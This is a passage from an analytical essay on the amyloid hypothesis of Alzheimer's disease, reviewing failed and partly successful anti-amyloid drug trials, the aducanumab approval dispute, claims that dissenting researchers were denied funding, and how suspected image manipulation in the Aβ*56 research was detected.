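An anti-amyloid antibody is a laboratory-made antibody that binds amyloid-beta, usually so that the brain clears it. The main side effect is ARIA, which is brain swelling or small bleeds visible on scans. Most people with ARIA have no symptoms, but it can be serious, and it limited the dose in the first large programme.

That programme tested bapineuzumab. A phase 2 trial with 234 patients missed both main goals, but the results looked better among patients who had received every dose and among those without the risk gene APOE4. The sponsors went ahead with four phase 3 trials in about 4,500 people. The first two enrolled 1,121 APOE4 carriers and 1,331 non-carriers, according to *Monoclonal Antibody Therapy in Alzheimer’s Disease*, and in 2012 they showed no benefit. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* describes how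 the sponsors had already dropped the highest dose because of ARIA and moved the 141 people on it to half that dose. *Bapineuzumab for mild to moderate Alzheimer’s disease* found no effect on brain amyloid levels in the other two trials, which the sponsors ended early.

Karran and Hardy concluded that the benefit of clearing plaque "remains to be tested". They were right about bapineuzumab, which left the plaque in place, so its trials could not test the effect of removing it. They also noted that about a quarter of the patients with mild disease in the bapineuzumab and solanezumab trials had no amyloid on their scans and could not have benefited.

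Lilly's solanezumab is the most informative case because the company went on to test the explanations for the drug's failure. The antibody binds single, dissolved amyloid-beta molecules, and Lilly hoped that removing them would draw more out of the plaques. Two phase 3 trials, EXPEDITION 1 and 2, enrolled 1,012 and 1,040 people with mild to moderate disease. The first failed, but its patients with mild disease seemed to do better on cognitive tests. Lilly therefore changed the main goal of the second trial, which was still running, to cognition in mild patients, but the trial missed that goal too. When researchers pooled the mild patients from both trials, they found that cognition declined about 34 per cent less on solanezumab than on placebo.

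Selkoe and Hardy took the lack of benefit in moderate patients as "proving the widely held assumption" that treatment should start in mild disease or earlier. It did not prove this, because a subgroup can appear to benefit by chance. Lilly tested the idea properly in a third trial of 2,129 people, all of whom had mild disease and amyloid on a scan. The trial failed in November 2016, and *Methodological Issues in Randomized Clinical Trials for Prodromal Alzheimer's and Parkinson's Disease* lists the result as "no efficacy".

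The A4 trial tested treatment even earlier. It gave solanezumab or placebo to 1,169 people aged 65 to 85 who had amyloid on their scans but normal cognition, and followed them for about four and a half years. The investigators quadrupled the dose partway through. In 2023 they reported that the treated group had declined slightly more than the placebo group, a difference that could be due to chance. Plaque kept building up in both groups, though about 40 per cent less with the drug.

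Karran and Hardy had said in advance that a drug would refute the hypothesis if it could "prevent or significantly delay" amyloid deposition without affecting the incidence of dementia. A4 came closer to this test than any earlier antibody trial, but everyone in it already had plaque, and it measured cognitive decline over a few years, not how many people eventually developed dementia.

If solanezumab attacked the wrong form of amyloid-beta, an antibody that also binds the small clusters called oligomers might do better. Crenezumab, from Roche's subsidiary Genentech, was such an antibody, and its phase 2 trials had also hinted at a benefit in patients with mild disease. Roche tested it in about 1,600 people with early disease but stopped in January 2019 after an interim analysis. In a separate trial, members of a large Colombian family who carried a presenilin mutation but had no symptoms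 received crenezumab for five to eight years. The results, reported in 2022, showed no significant benefit.

Gantenerumab, also from Roche, binds plaques directly. Roche stopped a first phase 3 trial in 2014, blamed the low dose, and tested a much higher dose in two trials with 1,965 people. This time the antibody removed a lot of plaque. In November 2022 Roche announced that decline had slowed by only 8 per cent in one trial and 6 per cent in the other, neither statistically significant. Defenders replied that the antibody had removed plaque more slowly than planned, with only about 28 per cent of treated patients falling below the usual threshold for a positive scan.

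### Why one failure cannot refute the hypothesis

No trial tests the amyloid hypothesis by itself. To predict that an antibody will help, we have to assume that amyloid-beta matters at that stage of the disease. We also need auxiliary assumptions: that the drug reaches the brain and removes enough of the right form of amyloid-beta, that the patients have Alzheimer's, that side effects do not cancel the benefit, and that the trial is long enough to show it. If patients do not improve, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the result does not show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. In *Are current etiological theories of Alzheimer's disease falsifiable?*, Costa and Liloia (2025) argue that it makes simple refutation a poor standard for judging theories of the disease.

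Tarenflurbil's failure provided no evidence about the amyloid hypothesis, because the auxiliary assumption that enough of the drug would reach the brain was badly wrong. The drug was supposed to make gamma-secretase produce shorter, less sticky fragments. This took about 250 micromolar in cell cultures, but mice given the drug had only one to three micromolar in their brains. Its developer still gave it or a placebo to 1,684 patients for 18 months. Karran and Hardy found the failure unsurprising.

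Costa and Liloia recommend treating theories as more or less probable and updating them with each result. Suppose a researcher is 70 per cent confident in the hypothesis. She gives each trial a 20 per cent chance of success if the hypothesis is true, because so much else can go wrong, and no chance if it is false. One failure should lower her confidence to 65 per cent, and ten failures with unrelated causes should lower it to 20 per cent. But if the same fault explains all ten, such as treating people too late, they count as one failure and she can stay at 65 per cent.

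Much of the dispute over amyloid is about which of these situations the field was in. Critics count the failed trials as if they were independent, while defenders attribute them to a few mistakes that companies kept repeating.

### Rescue or progress?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell a reasonable revision from an excuse. He described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters will not give up, surrounded by auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions that turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only explain away known results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, and then found Neptune where they had calculated it should be. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury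 strayed from its path, but nobody ever found it.

The explanations for the amyloid failures made predictions too, and by 2023 companies had tested most of them at least partly:

| Explanation | Prediction | What later trials found |
|---|---|---|
| Some patients had no amyloid | Selecting patients by scan will reveal a benefit | Solanezumab's third trial failed |
| Treatment came too late | Treating mild or symptomless people will work | Solanezumab, crenezumab and umibecestat failed |
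| The drug hit the wrong form of amyloid | Targeting clusters or plaques will work | Crenezumab and gantenerumab failed |
| Semagacestat was toxic | Blocking the other enzyme will work | BACE inhibitors made cognition worse |
| Too little plaque was removed | Clearing more of it will slow decline | Lecanemab and donanemab slowed decline modestly |

This record supports a serious case that the programme was degenerating. Four of the five predictions failed, and each failure led to another adjustment. Behl (2024), in *In 2024, the amyloid-cascade-hypothesis still remains a working hypothesis*, lists reappraisals by the hypothesis's founders in 2002, 2006, 2009 and 2016. Hardy told Quanta Magazine that he had once expected anti-amyloid drugs to be "like a magic bullet" and no longer does. The theory first predicted a cure and later only a small delay, so it lost most of what had made it worth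 pursuing. *The success-failure inversion in modern medicine* (2026) classes the amyloid hypothesis as degenerating in Lakatos's sense because its supporters accommodated failed trials without extending what it could predict. Costa and Liloia make a similar complaint about the move from plaques to toxic oligomers.

Defenders can answer that the hard core rests on genetic evidence, which none of these trials tested, and that the drugs mostly failed for reasons anyone could check. Scans showed that bapineuzumab left most of the plaque in place, and blood and brain measurements showed that tarenflurbil never reached a useful level. In 2014, when every phase 3 trial had failed, Karran and Hardy wrote that nobody had yet cleared established plaque thoroughly enough to learn whether doing so helps. Their argument implied the risky prediction that better clearance would slow decline, and it later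 did. *Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapies for Alzheimer's Disease* points out that amyloid could be a reasonable target even if it is not the ultimate cause.

The defenders are right about plaque removal, but the critics are right about most other points. The successful revision supports a modest version of the driver claim, that amyloid still contributes something once people are ill. It does not support the idea that treating people earlier with the same weak drugs would work. The initiation claim, that amyloid-beta starts the disease, was still untested in 2023 because no trial had thoroughly cleared plaque from healthy people.

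The companies also share the blame for how little the field learned. Karran and Hardy say the worst outcome of a phase 3 trial is that patients do not benefit and nobody can tell whether the drug affected amyloid as intended. For most of the programmes they reviewed, no one had established that it did. Supporters of the hypothesis can carry on after an expensive trial of this kind, even though critics count it as another failure.

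### Aducanumab

Biogen's antibody aducanumab seemed likely to settle the question. In an early trial with 165 participants, it cleared plaque in proportion to the dose, and people on the higher doses declined less. Selkoe and Hardy called this the strongest hint of benefit so far. In 2015 Biogen began two identical phase 3 trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 3,300 participants in total.

In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis had found that neither was likely to succeed. The analysis used data from about half of the participants, pooled the two trials and assumed that the drug would have a similar effect in each. In October Biogen announced that the fuller data showed different results. In EMERGE, people on the high dose had declined 22 per cent less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on the 18-point CDR-SB scale. In ENGAGE, people on the high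 dose had done slightly worse than those on placebo.

Biogen argued that dosing explained why the two trials conflicted. In 2017 it had changed the rules so that APOE4 carriers could receive the full dose, and the change had reached more people in EMERGE. This explanation is possible, but Biogen proposed it after seeing the results, and choosing the better of two trials afterwards greatly raises the risk of being misled by chance. The obvious next step was a third trial.

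Biogen applied for approval instead. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE, viewed on its own, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The FDA's statistical reviewer was also unconvinced.

In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug by another route, accelerated approval, which lets it accept a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit if the company runs a further trial to confirm it. The FDA used plaque on brain scans as the surrogate, although it had not asked its advisers to consider approval on that basis. Three of them resigned. Scientific American's opinion article *Alzheimer's, Inc* (2021) called the hypothesis "too big to fail". It reported that Biogen had set the price at $56,000 a year and that about 40 per cent of people on the high dose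 had experienced brain swelling or bleeding.

Few patients ever received aducanumab, even after its approval. Several large hospital systems refused to use it, and the European regulator rejected it in December 2021. Biogen halved the price, but in April 2022 Medicare, the US government's insurance scheme for older people, decided to pay for antibodies approved on a surrogate measure only when patients took them in a randomised trial. In January 2024 Biogen said that it would withdraw aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, citing its other priorities. The FDA had accepted uncertain evidence on the understanding that better evidence would follow, but Biogen never provided it.

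### Why companies kept going

The aducanumab decision gave amyloid an advantage over its rivals. To show that an antibody removes plaque, a company needs a few hundred patients and about a year of scans. A company with a drug against inflammation has no accepted surrogate, so it must show slower decline in a much larger and longer trial. Guth calls this "regulatory path dependency" and treats it as one of the main reasons for the repeated failures.

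The FDA's precedent of approving an Alzheimer's drug because it removes plaque cannot explain the failures in his data. The 12 very large trials he examines all began between 2010 and 2020, before the first such approval. The precedent matters for what companies have done since 2021.

His account of company finances is more plausible. An executive who cancels a billion-dollar programme has to explain the loss to investors at once, whereas one who continues and fails can blame the biology. A successful drug could also earn so much that a company could rationally pay for a large trial it expected to fail. At aducanumab's original price, 100,000 patients would have brought in $5.6 billion a year. Other companies had no reason to see such a trial as a waste, even if the field learned little from it.

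Guth goes too far when he presents the BACE trials as a refusal to learn. He writes that the third drug entered phase 3 after the first two had failed, and the fourth after the third. But by his own dates, all five of his BACE trials were under way by October 2016, four months before Merck stopped the first of them. Companies were racing one another, and large trials take years to report, so they could enrol thousands of volunteers to test a bad idea before any trial reported. Guth has a stronger case when he cites published warnings that beta-secretase has important functions in healthy neurons.

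Some of the scientists who interpreted the failures also had a stake in the outcome. In their 2016 review, Selkoe disclosed that he was a director of the biotechnology company Prothena, and Hardy disclosed that he consulted for Eisai, which was developing lecanemab. These ties do not make their arguments wrong, and companies working on amyloid naturally seek advice from the people who understand it best. But *Fallacies in Neuroscience* (2022) repeats the saying that it is hard to make people understand something when their salary depends on not understanding it, and doubts that the field will ever face the hypothesis's weaknesses honestly.

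### A disease defined by its biomarkers

A change in the definition of Alzheimer's disease also helped the hypothesis. Doctors traditionally diagnosed the disease from symptoms and confirmed it at autopsy. In 2018 the National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association published a research framework that defined it by biomarkers, which were measurements of amyloid and tau from scans or spinal fluid. Under this definition, people with abnormal amyloid and tau had Alzheimer's disease even if they had no symptoms, and people with dementia but no amyloid had a different disease.

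An Alzheimer's Association workgroup extended this approach to medical practice in 2024. Under its criteria, an abnormal result on an amyloid scan or on certain fluid tests, including some blood tests, is enough for a diagnosis. The workgroup advised doctors not to test people without symptoms, except in research, because no treatment had been approved for them.

There was good reason for the change, because doctors who rely on symptoms often get the diagnosis wrong. A quarter of the mild patients in the early antibody trials had no amyloid, and five of the 22 people in Nicoll and colleagues' autopsy study had died with other brain diseases. A trial that enrols such people will underestimate the effect of any drug that acts on amyloid.

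Now that Alzheimer's is defined by amyloid, someone who has the typical symptoms without amyloid can no longer count as evidence against the hypothesis, because by definition that person does not have the disease. The 2018 framework warned that it should not be used to restrict research on other ideas. Amyloid has nevertheless become an entry requirement even in trials of drugs that do not target it. Novo Nordisk's trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide, for example, accepted only people with evidence of amyloid. This requirement makes trials easier to compare, but they can show little about dementia that develops without amyloid.

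A rival group of researchers, the International Working Group, rejects the purely biological definition. Under its 2021 and 2024 proposals, a diagnosis requires both characteristic symptoms and abnormal biomarkers. The group describes healthy people with amyloid as "at risk", except those almost certain to fall ill, such as carriers of the inherited mutations. Its main argument is that many people with amyloid never develop dementia. Costa and Liloia cite a Minnesota study in which more than 60 per cent of people over 85 had significant amyloid but fewer than 10 per cent developed dementia.

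A 75-year-old with no symptoms and a positive scan has Alzheimer's disease under the 2024 criteria, but only a risk factor for it under the Working Group's. The difference affects what a drug company has to prove. A drug that removes plaque is already treating the patient if plaque is the disease. If plaque is only a risk factor, the company still has to show that fewer people develop dementia, just as makers of cholesterol drugs had to show that fewer people had heart attacks.

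## What happened to researchers who disagreed?

Because the amyloid hypothesis was so hard to refute by experiment, it mattered a lot whether scientists who doubted it could get money to test other ideas. Many say they could not. On 25 June 2019 the health news site STAT published Sharon Begley's investigation, *The Maddening Saga of How an Alzheimer's "Cabal" Thwarted Progress toward a Cure for Decades*. In more than two dozen interviews, scientists with other ideas told her that believers in the hypothesis had for decades influenced which papers top journals published and who received grants, tenure and speaking slots. Several called the people in control a "cabal".

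Begley wrote that the amyloid camp was "neither organized nor nefarious", and that its members sincerely thought concentrating money and attention on amyloid was the surest way to a drug. But she argued that they had still stifled the alternatives, and that this was a big reason why patients had no treatment. Charles Piller goes further in an extract from his book *Doctored*, in Science Friday's *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer’s Cure*, accusing amyloid's proponents of having "sidelined, starved for resources, and even bullied" their rivals. Scientific American repeated the "cabal" charge in its 2021 opinion article without adding any cases, so the argument still depends heavily on the people Begley interviewed.

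Most researchers who disagreed argued that amyloid was a product of the disease, or only one part of it, and therefore a poor target for drugs, though few thought it was irrelevant.

### One hostile reviewer

Ruth Itzhaki, a molecular neurobiologist at the University of Manchester, found herpes simplex virus type 1, which causes cold sores, in the brains of old people who had died with Alzheimer's. She found it in 1991, the year Hardy and Allsop argued that amyloid was central to the disease, and came to suspect that infection set off the amyloid deposits. In 2004 she applied unsuccessfully for one of the Alzheimer's Association's Zenith Fellowships, which the charity offered for work that might "challenge the prevailing orthodoxy". One of her four reviewers gave her scores of 10 out of 10. Another gave her 3 on key criteria because there was "no conclusive evidence" that the virus played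 a major role, and a third called the subject "a fringe topic".

The reviewer was right that the evidence was inconclusive. But the fellowship existed to support ideas without conclusive evidence, so this was an odd reason to mark her down.

Rachael Neve, a neuroscientist whose laboratory was one of the four that isolated the APP gene in 1987, reviewed applications for the same charity, the Alzheimer's Association. In *Rachael Neve*, an essay for the Good Science Project, Neve (2022) recalls that reviewers worked in pairs. She would give a proposal outside amyloid a 9, an amyloid proponent would give it a 1, and the charity would tell them to agree on a score. She writes that some of these proponents were angry with the applicants and determined that they should get nothing.

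Even a reviewer who isn't angry can sink a proposal with a low score. Three scores of 9 and one of 1 average 7, so a proposal that most of a panel considers outstanding can lose to one that everybody considers fairly good. Suppose that a quarter of reviewers in a field will mark down any proposal that ignores amyloid. Such a proposal, sent to four reviewers chosen at random, has only a 32 per cent chance of avoiding them all. If half of reviewers would mark it down, the chance is 6 per cent. If only a quarter would, an applicant who can afford to try three times, with new reviewers each time, has a 68 per cent chance of getting at least one panel with no such reviewer. This gives a large advantage to people with other money to live on while they wait.

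Two other researchers in Begley's account described similar experiences at NIH. Nikolaos Robakis of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai submitted proposals on how neurons survive that gave amyloid no role, and they scored too low for the study section to discuss. George Perry of the University of Texas at San Antonio said a friend on a panel had told him his grant was "sacked due to my anti-amyloid stance". A few weeks later, he said, the person responsible asked him at a meeting why he wrote articles questioning amyloid. Perry's story is second-hand, but it is one of the few in which someone gives the applicant's opinions, rather than the quality of his proposal, as the reason for rejection.

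### Rejections that counted twice

Nearly half a dozen journals turned down Itzhaki's paper on the virus before the *Journal of Medical Virology* accepted it. The journal was respectable but not a leading one, which counted against her in 2010, when a reviewer of one of her funding proposals complained that "very few" of her papers had appeared in the most highly regarded journals. If editors and grant reviewers share doubts, an applicant is penalized when a journal rejects her paper and again when a funder sees where it was published. With less money, she then produces weaker evidence for her next paper. Another researcher told Begley that a top journal had refused her paper because other journals had not published on the subject.

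Robert Moir, a neurobiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital who proposed that amyloid-beta is an immune response to microbes, had the same trouble. He could not place a paper and was publishing little else, according to Indigo Instruments, a laboratory supplier whose blog summarises a STAT profile of him. Mass General's *Unconventionality in Alzheimer's Research and the Pursuit of Validation* states that NIH often denied him funding because his hypothesis was unconventional. NIH turned down one of his proposals in June 2018 but invited him to resubmit it that October.

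Guth writes that Perry, who edited the *Journal of Alzheimer's Disease*, established it as a place for work that he and his colleagues had struggled to publish elsewhere, including the infection hypothesis and Perry's view that amyloid protects the brain. This gave dissenters an outlet, but it didn't stop reviewers from judging papers by the rank of the journal they appeared in.

In 1989 Neve and Bruce Yankner reported in *Science*, a leading journal, that the 99-unit stub of APP killed cultured neurons, whereas amyloid-beta did not in the same experiment. This evidence against amyloid appeared two years before the hypothesis took its present form. Around that time, NIH gave Neve a grant, with a high score, to study what APP normally does. When she tried to renew it, she writes, the hypothesis had "a steely grip on the field", and the renewal took three years, although she says she was more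 productive than ever. We cannot know whether reviewers had turned against her ideas or competition had become tougher, but her account fits the first explanation better than most accounts do.

### Advice to add amyloid

While Neve was trying to renew that grant, the NIH programme officer responsible for it advised her to bring in a collaborator who believed in amyloid. She has described this conversation at least three times. In Begley's article, the officer warned her that she would get no more grants from his institute without such a collaborator. In her own essay, he "recommended" a "pro-amyloid collaborator". Joanne Silberner, who interviewed her for The Free Press, reports only that he thought it would improve her chances.

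These could all be versions of the same remark, but a threat is much more serious than practical advice. The officer's later actions suggest he meant it as advice. When the renewal again scored below the level at which NIH would normally fund it, he used his discretion to fund it anyway. He seems to have understood what the reviewers wanted and tried to help her get past them. If anything, that is better evidence about the reviewers than a threat would have been. Neve adds that private donors with no stake in amyloid kept her laboratory open in the late 1990s.

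Scientists who added an amyloid experiment to a proposal to please grant reviewers would be counted as amyloid researchers in the funding figures. This probably made the field look more united than it was.

### Conferences and careers

Itzhaki applied every year to speak at the field's largest annual gathering, the Alzheimer's Association International Conference. She spoke once, for ten minutes in 2004, after Perry lobbied the organisers. In other years they let her present only a poster, which she said nobody influential came to see. Large conferences turn away most people who apply to speak, so one person's record proves little. But she told Begley that viruses never appeared on the list of meeting topics, which would have put anyone working on them at a disadvantage.

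Young scientists had more to lose. Malú Tansey studied inflammation in the brain. In 2002, during her first university talk as a junior faculty member, a senior colleague stood up and declared that inflammation had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. She moved mainly into Parkinson's disease, although in 2019 she still held two grants for work on inflammation in Alzheimer's. One of Robakis's junior researchers left for a safer subject, the blood-brain barrier, after his proposals failed. "That happened all the time," Robakis said. If he is right, interviews with established dissenters miss most of the people affected, because those people now work on something else and nobody asks them about Alzheimer's.

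### Companies and their advisers

Raymond Tesi, the INmune Bio executive, wanted to develop a drug against inflammation. From about 2010 he approached Lilly, Novartis and venture capitalists, but could barely get a meeting without an amyloid project. He blamed this on companies choosing their targets by asking the leading academics, who all told them to remove amyloid.

Daniel Alkon had run a neuroscience laboratory at NIH for much of his 30 years there before he tried to develop bryostatin, a compound that promotes the growth of synapses, the connections between neurons. He showed one large company evidence that it protected synapses and cleared some amyloid. The executives cared only whether it was excellent at stopping amyloid, and they declined. Most of the other companies he approached reacted similarly.

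When several companies consult the same few professors, their judgements are not independent, even though asking academics for advice is sensible. A company may also turn down an unproven compound for many other reasons. A long-serving industry scientist told Begley that the advice also protected executives. If they backed an amyloid drug that failed, they could say that the smartest academics had recommended it, but if another kind of drug failed, they would have nobody to share the blame.

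### How far to believe the witnesses

Nearly all this evidence is testimony from people who lost out, and Begley went looking for scientists outside the mainstream. Rejection is also common. Neve remembers the early 1980s as the high point of NIH funding, with a cut-off at 35 to 40 per cent, so most applications failed even then. Dennis Selkoe told The Free Press that funders had rejected some of his own amyloid grants and journals some of his papers. Showing bias would require comparing the success rates of proposals with and without amyloid that were otherwise equally good. Neither Begley's witnesses nor the researchers who answered them have offered such a comparison. Guth says that people who had built their careers on amyloid held a disproportionate number of seats on NIH panels and editorial boards, but he does not count them.

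Memory is also unreliable. Begley wrote that Neve left Alzheimer's research a decade after her 1987 discovery, but Neve describes continuing into the late 1990s and changing her main focus only "several years" before 2022. Her strong feelings may also affect her judgement of the science. She writes that at least two dozen trials cleared amyloid from patients' brains without helping them, but bapineuzumab and solanezumab, two of the most heavily tested antibodies, left most of the plaque in place. She also mentions that a prominent Harvard scientist was said to have "hated" her because she had isolated the APP gene without him. Dissenters may have mistaken some rivalry of this kind for hostility to their ideas.

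Several witnesses have a financial or reputational reason to exaggerate. Tesi and Alkon ran companies with competing drugs, and Perry's reputation rests partly on his opposition to the hypothesis.

Other accounts are harder to dismiss. Itzhaki was advising on an antiviral trial that a private foundation's reviewer said lacked "novelty", and she showed Begley the written comments. Robakis said that he had "definitely lost grants" for criticising amyloid, and because he had received NIH money continuously, his complaint can't be put down to a failed career. Thomas Südhof of Stanford, a Nobel laureate, told The Free Press that one or two reviewers too often block a good paper because it does not support a causal role for amyloid.

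Zaven Khachaturian is probably the most important witness, because he oversaw NIH's early funding of Alzheimer's research, knew how the panels worked and had not lost a grant. He told Begley that amyloid's supporters "came to permeate drug companies, journals, and NIH study sections". *Alzheimer's research*, a timeline for APM Reports (Beckstrom, 2019), quoted him the same year as saying that the idea had gradually become "an infallible belief system". But he was speaking long after the events and after the trials had failed, when it was easier to see the consensus as a mistake.

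Even a fair panel would have rejected many of these proposals. Amyloid had strong genetic evidence and most of the alternatives had much less support, so reviewers who gave them low scores may have been judging the evidence correctly. According to Guth's summary, Selkoe takes this position in a 2025 rebuttal, arguing that researchers converged on amyloid because the evidence was strong. Guth thinks the trial record can settle the matter, because if Selkoe were right, companies should have changed course as failures accumulated, and they kept going. But what companies did with their own money is very weak evidence of whether a study section in 1998 reviewed Neve's application fairly.

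The most important cases are those where reviewers seem to have applied a different standard. Reviewers at a fund for unorthodox work marked Itzhaki down for being unorthodox, an NIH official told Neve whose support her proposal needed, and a panel member challenged Perry over his published opinions. Proposals outside amyloid therefore probably faced a higher bar, at least from the early 1990s to about 2010, though how much higher is unknown. NIH could find out by comparing the scores of old applications in its records, including the rejected ones.

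### The replies

Leading amyloid researchers told Begley that the real problem was a shortage of money. Paul Aisen of the University of Southern California said it was "our responsibility to choose studies that are the most promising", and rejected the idea that more openness would have brought faster progress. Selkoe also blamed low NIH funding from the 1980s through the 2000s and denied any deliberate attempt to block other approaches. But unlike Aisen, he said he had "no doubt" that the field would have got further with broader research.

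Small budgets explain why NIH rejected so many proposals, but not which ones it rejected. When a panel can fund only one proposal in ten, a slight preference among its members can decide which one, so scarcity would have made any bias towards amyloid more damaging. Rival ideas did do better when money became plentiful, as the budget argument predicts. NIH's spending on dementia more than quadrupled between 2008 and 2019, and in those years it agreed to fund a trial of an antiviral drug in 130 patients. But the most prominent amyloid drugs were failing at the same time, which gave reviewers a new reason to look elsewhere, so the change does not show whether scarcity or bias had held rival ideas back.

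Piller's book revived the dispute in 2025. Hardy, whom Piller names as a member of the "cabal", replied in a comment on Alzforum's *The Bad Medicine of Doctored* (2025). He wrote that he had taken up genetics because it requires no assumptions about the cause of a disease, and had backed the amyloid hypothesis only when the mutations supported it. He suggested that anyone looking for a cabal might examine the critics who have built their careers on attacking the hypothesis. Hardy disclosed that he had consulted for Eisai, Lilly and Roche. In *Comments from Charles Piller regarding attacks on Doctored* (2025), Piller answered that many of his critics depend on makers of anti-amyloid drugs for research money or consulting fees. He also described the problem as "a kind of groupthink", in which grants and careers depend on an idea that institutions accept largely on faith. This description is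 closer to Begley's charge than to an allegation of conspiracy.

Bart De Strooper, of University College London and the University of Leuven, is a better counterexample than Hardy. On Alzforum he attacked Piller's reporting, but he has also criticised the hypothesis. In 2012 he questioned in *Nature Neuroscience* whether toxic oligomers had been properly defined, and in 2016 he argued that a simple chain of causes from amyloid to dementia was "incompatible with clinical observations". He remained a leading figure in the field. So by the 2010s an established scientist could publish sharp criticism, at least if he accepted that amyloid matters. A junior researcher might not have been able to win a first grant with the same argument in 1998.

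De Strooper, Aisen and Selkoe were among 25 scientists who signed a letter to the *New York Times* in January 2025 defending the field against Piller. Tansey signed it too. The signatories objected to discrediting thousands of researchers because of a few dishonest ones, and looked forward to treatments that act on more than plaques. The letter does not mention how reviewers treated rival ideas, so Tansey could agree with it without withdrawing anything she had told Begley about 2002.

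*The amyloid Western blot* (2022), a blog post since updated with responses to Piller's book, quotes a rebuttal, apparently by Selkoe, saying that only 14 of the 68 drug trials that the National Institute on Aging was supporting in September 2024 focused on amyloid. This is good evidence that the institute no longer neglects other approaches, but it doesn't cover the 1990s and 2000s, when most of the dissenters say they lost their grants. A reviewer for The Spectator considered the evidence for amyloid's role overwhelming and Piller's account one-sided, but still allowed that there might be some truth in the complaint about research budgets.

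Amyloid researchers also faced rejection in 2025. According to Alzforum, *Nature* commissioned a review of Piller's book from Hardy, then declined it because readers might see it as "blowback", and the *New York Times* did not reply to the 25 signatories. Hardy complained that others who tried to speak up "were shut down by Science". Like Itzhaki and Neve, they concluded that the people in charge did not want to hear them. The editors may have had good reasons, as some of the grant reviewers no doubt did, but an author who receives only a refusal cannot tell.

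Even without a cabal, reviewers who had never met could have blocked the same proposals because each was convinced that amyloid caused Alzheimer's. They would be less to blame than a cabal, but the problem would be harder to fix, because replacing a few powerful people would change very little.

Selkoe has since moved away from his concession. After lecanemab's trial succeeded, he told The Free Press that "greater focus might have enabled the field to achieve this breakthrough" sooner. He had consulted for Eisai, one of the drug's makers. Both of his statements could be true if the budget had been larger, but given the money NIH had in those years, more focus on amyloid would have left even less for Itzhaki, Neve and the others.

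## How was image manipulation exposed, and how much did it matter?

The complaints of Itzhaki, Neve and other dissenters got little attention outside the field, but a suspected fraud got far more. In July 2022 *Science* published Charles Piller's *Blots on a field?*, with evidence that someone had doctored images in one of the most cited Alzheimer's papers of the century. The amyloid hypothesis itself was not built on fraud, although many people took the article to mean that it was. Still, the suspect paper had more influence than defenders of the hypothesis now admit.

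### Western blots and how people check them

Most of the disputed images are western blots, which researchers use to see which proteins a tissue sample contains and roughly how much of each. They load samples into separate lanes at the top of a gel and apply an electric current, which moves small proteins further through the gel than large ones. They then transfer the proteins to a membrane and add antibodies that stick to the protein of interest and carry a visible tag. Each tagged protein appears as a band, whose position indicates the protein's size and whose intensity indicates the amount.

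Western blots are easy to falsify because they are images of dark smudges. Someone can paste in a band to suggest that a protein is present, erase an unwanted band, copy a strong band over a weak one, join lanes from different experiments, or reuse an old blot under a new label. Joining lanes can be legitimate, as when researchers leave out irrelevant lanes and mark the cut.

Genuine bands differ in small ways because no two lanes run identically. People who check images by eye therefore look for bands with the same outline and specks, repeated patches of background, and straight edges where the background suddenly changes. They also look for flipped or stretched copies.

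Software makes the comparison more precise. Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, used it on pairs of bands that looked suspiciously alike:

1. He adjusted the two bands to the same contrast.
2. He turned the backgrounds black, coloured one band red and the other green, and matched their size and orientation.
3. He laid one over the other. Identical areas appear yellow, and differences appear red or green.
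4. He calculated the correlation between them, pixel by pixel.

If aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness of the same pixel in the two bands, and ā and b̄ are the average brightness of each band, the standard formula is:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

The correlation is 1 if the bands are identical or if one is a paler version of the other, so a forger cannot hide a copy by changing its brightness. Two genuine bands usually have some correlation, because both are dark in the middle and pale at the edges. The pair that *Science* used to illustrate Schrag's method scored 0.98.

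That number is less conclusive than it looks. *The amyloid Western blot* objects that nobody had validated Schrag's way of aligning bands. It also quotes Karen Ashe, senior author on the paper in question, replying that neighbouring bands can have similar shapes without being copies. A blot with 40 bands also contains 780 possible pairs, so a checker who picks the closest pair and then resizes it to fit will get a high score even from a genuine blot. To know how surprising 0.98 is, we would need the scores of the closest pairs in many genuine blots. Matching specks and background noise are better evidence than a matching outline, because specks and noise arise at random.

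Schrag describes his findings as "red flags, not final conclusions", because proof would require the original, uncropped images. Some dishonesty leaves no trace in an image. In his comment on Alzforum, John Hardy says biased selection of data is perhaps the most important kind of fraud that nobody can yet detect.

### The rise of Aβ∗56

By the early 2000s many researchers suspected that oligomers, small soluble clusters of amyloid-beta, did more harm than plaques, but nobody had shown that any particular oligomer damaged memory. Sylvain Lesné, a scientist in Ashe's laboratory at the University of Minnesota, seemed to show this for one oligomer in *A specific amyloid-beta protein assembly in the brain impairs memory* (Lesné, Koh and colleagues, 2006), published in *Nature* on 16 March 2006.

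The team used mice that Ashe had engineered to produce human amyloid-beta. These mice had normal memory until six months of age, then developed memory problems without losing neurons. Lesné and his colleagues reported finding an oligomer that built up as memory declined. They named it Aβ∗56 (pronounced "amyloid beta star 56") after its molecular weight. When they isolated it and injected it into young rats, the rats became much worse at remembering where a hidden platform was.

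*Nature* ran an editorial calling Aβ∗56 "a star suspect", and less than two weeks later Ashe won a major neuroscience prize, partly for this line of research. By 2022 about 2,300 articles had cited the paper. Only four other reports of basic Alzheimer's research published since 2006 had been cited more often. Lesné got his own laboratory at Minnesota in 2009 and continued to study Aβ∗56.

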